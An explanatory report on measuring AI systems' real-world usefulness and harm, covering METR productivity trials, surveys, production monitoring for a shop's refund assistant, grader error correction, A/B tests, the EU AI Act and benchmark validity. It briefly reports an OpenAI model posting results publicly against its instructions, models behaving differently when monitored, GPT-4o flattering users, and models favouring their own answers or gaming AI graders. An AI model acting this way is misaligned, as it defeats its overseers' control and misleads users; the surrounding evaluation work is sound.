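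By then, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and reduces the other four to half an hour each. Across all ten, it cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias.

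METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Timing had also become difficult because some developers did something unrelated while an AI agent worked on a task, and they struggled to say how long they had spent on each.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data very weak evidence of how much more. A reanalysis partly supports METR's account of the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to hold back tasks of that kind, the overall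 estimate would be too low.

Refusal shows that developers value the tools, but not necessarily because the tools save time. Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort.

### Faster work and more valuable work

A survey can reach people who would refuse a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, separately, how much AI increased the value of their work to them, their team or its leaders. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed and, depending on the question's wording, a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value.

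METR (2026) explains in a note on task substitution why the two can differ. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change. If the engineer keeps the same split, they now produce four documents and eight code changes a day instead of four of each.

| What METR compares | Before AI | With AI | Gain |
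|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 4 code changes) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 8 code changes) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |
| Value, if it equals √(documents × code changes) | 4 | 5.66 | 41% |

The gain in value falls between the other two because the engineer has shifted towards work that AI sped up, some of which wasn't worth doing before. If AI instead cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the gaps widen, with gains of 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they do.

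The survey's answers, too, are estimates rather than measurements. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

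Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was finding a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different people and quantities. But nobody has shown that the survey's respondents judged their own work better than the trial's developers did. The survey is better evidence of what technical workers believe, including how they distinguish speed from value, than of the size of either gain.

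### Repairing the design

METR has proposed several solutions, including giving every participant the same fixed task so that nobody can withhold the tasks AI does best. This makes the trial less realistic. In an earlier experiment with a fixed task, programmers built a basic web server and finished 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues had criticised that task as unlike most software work and probably similar to the model's training data. They let developers bring their own tasks to avoid this problem, so returning to fixed tasks brings it back.

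Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay should reduce refusals, since more people will tolerate two days without AI than two months. The pay may have to be generous, because the median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards those answers as weak evidence, however. A short trial also leaves people little time to learn or to grow careless.

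METR's third proposal is to randomise whole people, so that each participant uses AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to pick their tasks with random assignment in mind. However, a person facing weeks without AI has more reason to refuse to take part, and METR expects this selection problem to get worse. The design effect also returns. With 57 developers, 14 tasks each and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, 800 tasks would give about as much information as 220 independent tasks.

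Whole-person randomisation is more practical for the shop than it was for METR, because employees don't choose which customers write to them. Refusals would still matter, so the shop should record who declined and why.

METR's newest trial avoids the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from 30 November, describes the pilot, which randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

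This design is promising for anyone deciding whether to upgrade, but the pilot used only one task, and a task whose completion a computer can time may suit AI unusually well. The design also doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons back to an old trial that had an unaided group, but errors would build up at every link, and the links would hold only for similar people doing similar work.

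### Watched workers, short trials and old models

People who know someone is watching their screen may concentrate harder or follow rules they normally ignore. If this happens equally in both groups, the comparison is still fair, although the times won't match those of an ordinary week. An unequal effect can bias the comparison. For example, an employee might check every draft carefully during the trial and skim them once it ends, which would make the assistant look safer than it is.

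Observation can also encourage people to use AI more than they otherwise would. Some developers in METR's first trial said they had done so because of the experiment, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use. Recording screens also let METR check for cheating, and it found only three cases in recordings of 54 tasks. The shop could use ordinary software logs for most of its trial and record screens for a small random sample. It could keep checking the logs after the trial to see whether employees' habits change.

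Short trials miss effects that take longer to develop. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, which is evidence against a quick learning effect but doesn't show what happens after a year. Lengthening a trial can help, but Paskov and colleagues note that longer, more realistic trials also give participants more chances to share tips, obtain forbidden tools or receive a model update.

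The longer a trial takes, the more outdated the models it tested are when the results come out. METR measures the length of software tasks that a public model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it nearly quadruples in seven months, roughly the time between the biology trial's mid-2025 models and its publication. A null result for last year's model is therefore poor evidence that current models won't help.

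Companies can sometimes provide more recent evidence from their own staff, but outsiders can't always check it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's own trials are slower, but their data are public, so others can reanalyse them.

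### Evidence that trials can keep up

The most direct evidence would be a series of trials with results published while companies still use the models tested. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running them every six months, separately from companies' release schedules. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, rather than a lack of money.

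*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a faster study in which engineers attempt a standard set of tasks with each new model. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000. The proposal saves money by estimating how long the tasks would take without AI instead of measuring it. Errors in those estimates would make the measured benefit wrong, so the organisers would need to check some of the estimates by having people do the tasks without AI.

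Running trials faster won't help if the people who benefit most from AI don't take part. Each trial should report how many people declined, how many tasks participants withheld and how many they abandoned in each group. Researchers could then offer a random sample of the refusers much higher pay. The change in the estimate when they join would show how much refusals had biased the lower-paid trials.

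Results also need to remain useful after the model changes. Researchers can test this by publishing a prediction for the next model before they run the next trial. They can also have the same people do fixed tasks and their ordinary work, to see whether both favour the same model. If the predictions are close and both kinds of task favour the same model, a company could run a short fixed-task trial at each upgrade and a full workflow trial once a year. If the predictions were repeatedly wrong, each result would apply only to the version tested, which for many products would be replaced before the company could use the results.

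## The case for learning from live use

A workflow trial includes only the customers who write in during the weeks it runs. Advocates of production monitoring argue that the worst surprises come from situations nobody planned for, and that these situations occur only in live use.

Suppose the shop's requests come in 20 kinds and ten languages, from five types of customer, with the order record in any of ten states. That makes 10,000 combinations, of which 200 test cases can cover at most 2%. Over a year, customers will reach many of the others without anyone having to think of them first. They will also attach photographs of the wrong parcel and write in while the payment system is down. Fraudsters will keep trying to cheat the system for longer than a paid tester would.

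Live use also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because the logs record how a model behaves with real customers. But Rao and colleagues point out that a model might also behave differently when it detects that someone is monitoring it.

### Developers who defend gradual release

OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model because it worried about malicious uses. It later adopted "iterative deployment", releasing a series of increasingly useful systems and studying each one in use. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as explaining that it must "learn from the current system" to make the next one safe.

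OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour that the company's existing tests had not caught. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for very long periods was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to an internal channel, but it followed the contest's rules instead and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up before getting that far.

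OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When it reran a few situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

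This is good evidence for limited, closely watched use, but weaker evidence for releasing a system to the public and learning from complaints, because the users were OpenAI's own staff. Longer offline tests might have exposed the same behaviour, and OpenAI has now built some. Pausing access also couldn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

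There is also a theoretical argument, as NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The shop still has to count how often its own customers run into a problem, because no proof can establish that rate.

### Inside a monitoring system

The shop gives every case a number and attaches it to every record from that case: the customer's message, the model version and instructions, each database lookup, the draft, the employee's edits, the final refund and any later complaint. Without a shared number, nobody can piece together these records from separate systems. Rao and colleagues identified fragmented logging as one of the obstacles from 87 papers and three workshops. The shop should leave card numbers out of the log and delete old records on a schedule.

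The log has to keep whole cases because single actions can look harmless. Three $40 refunds are each below a $100 limit, but they are a problem if they are all for the same $60 order.

Next, the shop chooses which cases people will read. A simple random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it wastes effort when errors are rare. Reviewers can read more cases where they expect trouble, as long as they weight the results afterwards. Suppose one quarter brings 100,000 cases, and 2,000 of them lead to a complaint. Reviewers read 200 cases with a complaint and find 60 wrong refunds (30%). They read 200 cases without a complaint and find two (1%). Pooling the samples gives 62 in 400, or 15.5%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its real size gives

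(2,000 × 0.30 + 98,000 × 0.01) / 100,000 = 1.58%

About 980 of those 1,580 wrong refunds went to customers who never complained, some of whom presumably got too much money. That estimate is extrapolated from two cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 120 to 3,500, but a shop that read only its complaints would have had no estimate of these errors.

Reviewers can't read 400,000 cases a year, so an AI grader labels the rest for problems such as wrong amounts, invented policies and rudeness. As with the offline grader, people also label a random sample without seeing the AI's labels.

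Complaints come from customers, employees, banks that reverse payments and occasionally journalists. Someone matches each complaint to its case number, classifies it as misuse, such as fraud, or a malfunction, such as an invented policy, and then searches the logs for similar cases. NIST uses these two categories in its 2026 slides on AI incidents. Pop-up surveys may add little, since one workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore these surveys or answer only when unhappy.

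Drift is a gradual change in the requests or in how well the system handles them. One way to detect it is to track how often employees edit a draft. If they edited 20% of drafts in the weeks after release, and the shop handles about 7,700 cases a week, then

standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 7,700) ≈ 0.46 percentage points

An alert set at three standard errors would go off below 18.6% or above 21.4%. A fall in edits matters too, because employees may have stopped reading the drafts. Chance alone would trigger this alert about once in 370 weeks, but a shop with 50 such measures would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. Cases handled by the same employee resemble each other, which would make false alarms more frequent. The shop should compare each week with the period just after release, because comparing it with the week before would miss a rate that rises by a tenth of a point a week.

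When an alert goes off, engineers can rerun the offline test. A lower score suggests that the assistant has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model. If the score is the same, the customers or employees have probably changed.

An alert is useless if nobody may act on it. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies often have no clear plan for what to do when they detect an anomaly. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed. It recommends that every system have a containment plan before release, covering what to do with the system in the meantime and who makes the decisions. The shop's plan might look like this:

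| Signal | Who receives the alert | What they can do without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refund sent to the wrong person | Engineer on duty and payments manager | Switch the assistant off |
| Edit rate outside its limits | Engineers | Return to the previous version |
| Several similar complaints | Complaints manager | Reopen the cases and contact the customers |
| New wording used for fraud | Security staff | Lower the refund limit or require a second approval |

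### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Small grading errors matter a great deal when the harm is rare. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the general form of the correction that the shop used for its offline grader:

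true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 2 cases in every 1,000, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Then

true rate = (0.002 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.899 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1.1 per 1,000. In a year of 400,000 cases, the grader would raise 800 flags. About half would be false alarms, and it would miss roughly 45 bad cases.

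This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99.8%, false alarms would account for every flag and the estimate would be zero. To measure specificity, people might check 10,000 acceptable cases and find ten false alarms. By chance, they could easily have found five, which would make the estimate 1.7 per 1,000, or 18, which would make it 0.2 per 1,000.

With only 800 flags, people can read them all and remove the false alarms. Finding the missed cases is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain 0.1 of them on average. The shop would do better to read the cases that the grader nearly flagged. It also has to keep measuring both error rates, since the grader may miss new kinds of fraud.

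### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Graders count problems that someone has already defined. Analysts would normally find new ones by reading conversations, but people who have told a chatbot about an illness or a debt may not want theirs read.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn from live use. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) explains that the scale and variety of use make it very hard to know what people do with language models, let alone monitor every use for safety. Anthropic's own model, Claude, summarises each conversation, and Clio groups similar summaries and describes each group. The aim is to filter out private details long before anyone sees the groups (Willison, 2024). Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes further safeguards, including a minimum size for each group.

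One argument for learning from live use is that analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that coding, writing and research were the most common uses, and that conversations in Japanese discussed care for the elderly more often than those in other languages. Anthropic also used the tool described in the paper to find coordinated attempts at abuse and to watch for unexpected problems after launches.

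A minimum group size that protects individuals can also hide the rarest failures. If the shop set its minimum at 50 conversations, an error that affected 20 customers in a year would never appear as a group of its own. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this trade-off between privacy and detail.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams use Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights that August, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researcher sees only the categories and their percentages. A Stanford University team found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, defined as those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

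Claude is the grader here, and its mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Researchers therefore can't directly measure its sensitivity and specificity on them, which they would need to do to use the correction formula. Anthropic had the teams test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which contains less casual and creative use, so a grader's error rates can evidently change with the population.

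### A/B tests and causes

In the same pilot, a team at the University of Oxford found that when Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive. Warm replies may make people more positive, or positive people may get warmer replies, and the logs can't show which.

The shop could make a more expensive mistake. Suppose complaints follow 1% of simple cases and 4% of difficult ones, whether or not an employee uses the assistant. Employees prefer to use it for simple cases, which make up five-sixths of the cases with the assistant but only half of the others. The complaint rates are then

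with the assistant: 5/6 × 1% + 1/6 × 4% = 1.5%

without it: 1/2 × 1% + 1/2 × 4% = 2.5%

The assistant appears to cut complaints by 40%, although it has no effect. Comparing simple cases with simple cases would expose the error, but only if the shop had recorded how difficult each case was. Its records will always miss some differences, such as which customers were already angry.

An A/B test deals with both kinds of difference by assigning customers to versions at random. Software combines each customer's account number with the name of the test and turns the result into an effectively random number, which decides whether the customer gets version A or B. The same customer always gets the same version. Before comparing complaints, engineers check that the groups are about the right size. If a planned 50/50 split of 160,000 customers comes out as 52/48, the gap is too large to attribute to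 chance, and a fault is probably losing records from one group.

The shop also has to decide in advance how many customers it needs. With n customers in each group and a complaint rate of about p, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Since 2 × 2.8² is about 16,

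n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

To detect a rise in complaints from 2.0% to 2.2%,

n ≈ 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² = 78,400

or about 80,000 customers in each group. The shop has 400,000 customers a year, so it would need nearly five months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number of customers. A rise from 2% to 3% is much easier, at roughly 4,000 per group.

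The comparison is too small to reliably detect changes in rare harms. If the new version doubled the rate of a serious error from one case in 20,000 to two, the shop would need nearly 500,000 customers in each group to have the same chance of noticing. It would do better to investigate every such error individually.

Engineers often want to check the results early. If they check ten times and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions rises from 5% to about 19%. They should either wait for the planned number of customers or use a stricter threshold meant for repeated checks. Even a perfect A/B test compares only outcomes that the shop records before the test ends, and it can't settle whether the shop should have asked its customers before running the test.

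### What the logs leave out

Logs don't capture all use. An employee may paste a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal phone, a practice that participants in NIST's workshops described as an obstacle to monitoring. Companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can see little of how people use them.

Harm can also occur outside the conversation or long after it. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a guarantee has expired, the log shows a polite conversation and a closed case, but the customer pays for a repair eight months later. Other harms are tiny for each person but serious in total. Rao and colleagues, following Paeth and colleagues, ask how an incident system can record harm that is spread over thousands of people and can't be observed in any one of them.

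Users don't complain about failures they don't notice or failures they enjoy. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which is the kind of failure many people would not think to report. Analysing conversations only partly solves this problem, because logs don't reliably show what users intended.

Employees may also adapt to whatever the shop measures. If managers reward a low edit rate, employees will stop editing, and the drafts will appear to improve.

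Outside researchers see much less of this live use. According to Anthropic, they can either read the analyses that AI companies choose to publish or use public collections of conversations that overrepresent casual use. Anthropic's pilot gave three teams another option. Their contracts let them publish findings inconvenient to Anthropic, which could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules. The company altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study. But the process was slow and expensive, and Anthropic hasn't decided how far it can expand the programme.

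Public incident databases are an imperfect substitute because each uses its own criteria and companies have little incentive to report their failures. One workshop participant also thought the databases depended too much on news coverage.

### The EU's monitoring duty

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor the system in proportion to its risks (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement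 agencies.

The shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. If the shop used an AI system to screen job applicants, that system probably would be, because the Act's list includes employment, along with education, policing, migration and access to essential services.

Providers of some products that contain AI may have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. Article 72 has no start date of its own, so it falls under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But an amending law published in July 2026 postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI, such as safety components, in products that already have EU safety rules. Digital Policy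 Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* still records the monitoring duty as in force since August 2026 for some of those products.

The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template. For the listed uses, this could give providers only three months to prepare before the main requirements take effect. Article 72 also doesn't require providers to publish their findings, so it does little for outside researchers.

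In the United States, NIST has so far concentrated on finding out what companies need. The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues lists gaps and open questions, such as how often to monitor and how much to automate. In May, NIST held a workshop on incidents with more than 400 participants, and in November it published the findings. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026; SI stands for "super intelligence") covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance on responding to incidents. It also plans work on collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users.

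## Whether offline scores predict results in use

A shop choosing between two models often has little besides offline scores. If one model passes 90% of the test cases and the other passes 80%, the shop might infer that the first model will do better with real customers, and also that it will handle about 90% of their cases correctly. The first inference can be right even when the second is wrong. For example, a test that overstates every model's performance with real customers by 24 points still ranks the models correctly.

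Defenders of offline tests use scores to choose between versions, so they mainly need the scores to rank versions in the same order as results in use. Critics argue that even the ranking can be wrong, because a grader may reward things that users don't need, and people may work better with a lower-scoring model. A company deciding whether to buy an assistant at all also needs to know how much it would help, because even the best of five models may not be worth its price.

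### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of how far scores on SWE-bench Verified overstate the usefulness of AI-written code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects, where they decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

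Maintainers don't always agree, so a rejection may reflect a strict reviewer rather than bad code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore calculated

adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an acceptable change / 0.68

so a model with acceptable changes on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment, because the human changes all pass the tests.

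Before adjusting for strict reviewers, the acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is rough because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes. Its 95% interval is about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even with a baseline of 55%, the gap would be more than 15 points.

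Maintainers rejected some of the changes only because they were untidy, for example too long or not in the project's style. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the original problem. METR also tried counting every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. Even by this more lenient standard, scores were about half the automated ones, so minor objections can't explain most of the gap.

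The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The study is good evidence about the value of a single unattended attempt, but it doesn't show how much work a developer would need to do to finish each task.

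Tests can also reject valid solutions, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR checked changes that had failed the tests and found valid solutions for only one of 27 problems, though this sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate.

METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and its results partly support this. The benchmark clearly separated the oldest model (30 passing changes) from the newest (63). It was less informative about models with closer scores. Claude 4 Opus had 60 passing changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose, because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. GPT-5 had 61, about as many as Claude 4 Opus, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

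It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than the automated scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

### Medical advice through a person

The maintainers judged finished work, but a member of the public who asks a model for medical advice also has to describe the problem and interpret the answer. Mistakes at either step can lead to a bad result even when the model is good. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, tested this with 1,298 participants in the UK and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms, such as gallstones or anaemia, and choose an action,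 such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Compared with the control group |
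|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | No better |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No better |

The models' score for identifying conditions fell by at least 60 points once people were involved, while the score for choosing an action fell by at least 12. Even within one study, then, applying a fixed discount to the offline scores couldn't have predicted the results with people. The control group matters just as much, because without it, a developer who had correctly forecast that people would identify a third of the conditions might still have assumed that the models were helping.

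The researchers read the conversations in 30 cases to find out what had gone wrong. According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Medicine*, 2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Thirty cases are enough to identify these problems but not to estimate how common each one is.

Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures either. This is probably because a simulated patient starts with a full description of the case and can state it clearly when asked, whereas a real person has to work out which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe. The shop would have the same problem if it tested its assistant only with simulated customers, who never forget their order number or misread a reply.

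The participants weren't ill, so the trial only approximates live use. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The models also date from 2024, and the much stronger ones that have replaced them may be better at follow-up questions, so these percentages are a poor guide to what people would achieve today. The biology trial with mid-2025 models showed a similar gap between benchmarks and novices' results, which suggests that the problem didn't end with the 2024 models. To find out whether it persists, researchers would have to repeat the Oxford trial with current models and a new control group, since search engines have changed too.

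### Two rankings of medical AI

The best medical evidence for offline rankings comes from a comparison by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They tested three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises the results. The general models did better on 500 exam-style questions, 500 items from HealthBench (a benchmark of health conversations) and 100 questions that physicians had asked a general-purpose model during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the physicians' questions without knowing which system had produced them, and the specialised products did about as well as Google's AI search summaries.

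A hospital relying on the exam scores would therefore have chosen the same kind of product as the clinicians did. This supports the ranking claim, although telling two groups of products apart is easier than correctly ranking products with similar performance.

Another study from the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. A group of 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer versions of the other two general models. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

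Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. The earlier study took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and clinicians may bring different questions to different tools. That study's 12 raters came from one institution and scored each answer separately, whereas Feng and colleagues' raters came from 36 states and compared answers side by side within their own specialties.

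The source of the questions probably doesn't fully explain why the ranking reversed. Feng and colleagues also included 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence scored higher on those too, though its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points. In the other study, the general models had scored higher on the same benchmark. Differences in the raters, the scoring method or the model versions may therefore have contributed.

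OpenEvidence also had a stake in the result. It emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the people it contacted completed the evaluation. The researchers have no affiliation with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

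Both studies used real questions, but they were still offline tests because clinicians only rated the answers and nobody used them to treat a patient. Like test scores, ratings are predictions of how the answers would affect patients, and the two studies' ratings conflict.

The choice of grader can alter the ranking even when the questions and answers stay the same. Feng and colleagues had each of the three general models grade the same pairs of answers as the physicians. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

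tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Agreement ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Averaged over the five measures, agreement with the physicians was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three AI graders gave −0.067, lower than Gemini or Claude alone. These figures are imprecise because four systems give only six pairs to compare. The AI graders generally ranked the same system first as the physicians did, but they ranked the others differently and exaggerated the margins between systems. An offline test with such a grader could identify the best system but mislead a buyer who can't afford it and has to choose among the rest.

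### Current models at real work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed the basic method of choosing tasks that people do regularly in their jobs, judging how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. The judgements are subjective, but they come from people who know what the work requires.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Kelly Hong reported a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Leading the index therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work, at least for this employer. The index's ranking could still be correct, because even the best of the six models can fall short of a fixed standard.

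The Remote Labor Index tests AI on entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Over roughly the same months, the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, climbed to 80.3%. Both measures rose rapidly, which supports using benchmarks to judge the direction of progress. However, the coding score was five times the success rate on freelance projects, so it would have been a poor estimate of success at freelance work in general. The comparison is loose because the two tests cover different kinds of work.

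Users may also disagree with the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the top two models on Epoch's index, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes feedback on it as mostly negative. Mowshowitz thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. If so, tests with AI graders would overstate its usefulness more than that of its rivals, making the ranking less accurate. This is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to post. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company has "more work ahead" on making its models pleasant to use.

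### Measuring predictive validity

The shop can check both ranking and size for its own offline tests, as long as it measures results in use the same way every time. Here are invented figures for two tests and five releases:

| Release | Score on test A | Score on test B | Cases closed correctly in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 72% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 4 | 85% | 73% | 75% |
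| 5 | 95% | 76% | 77% |

Five releases make ten pairs. Test A puts all ten in the right order, so its tau is 1. Test B gets seven right and three wrong, so its tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

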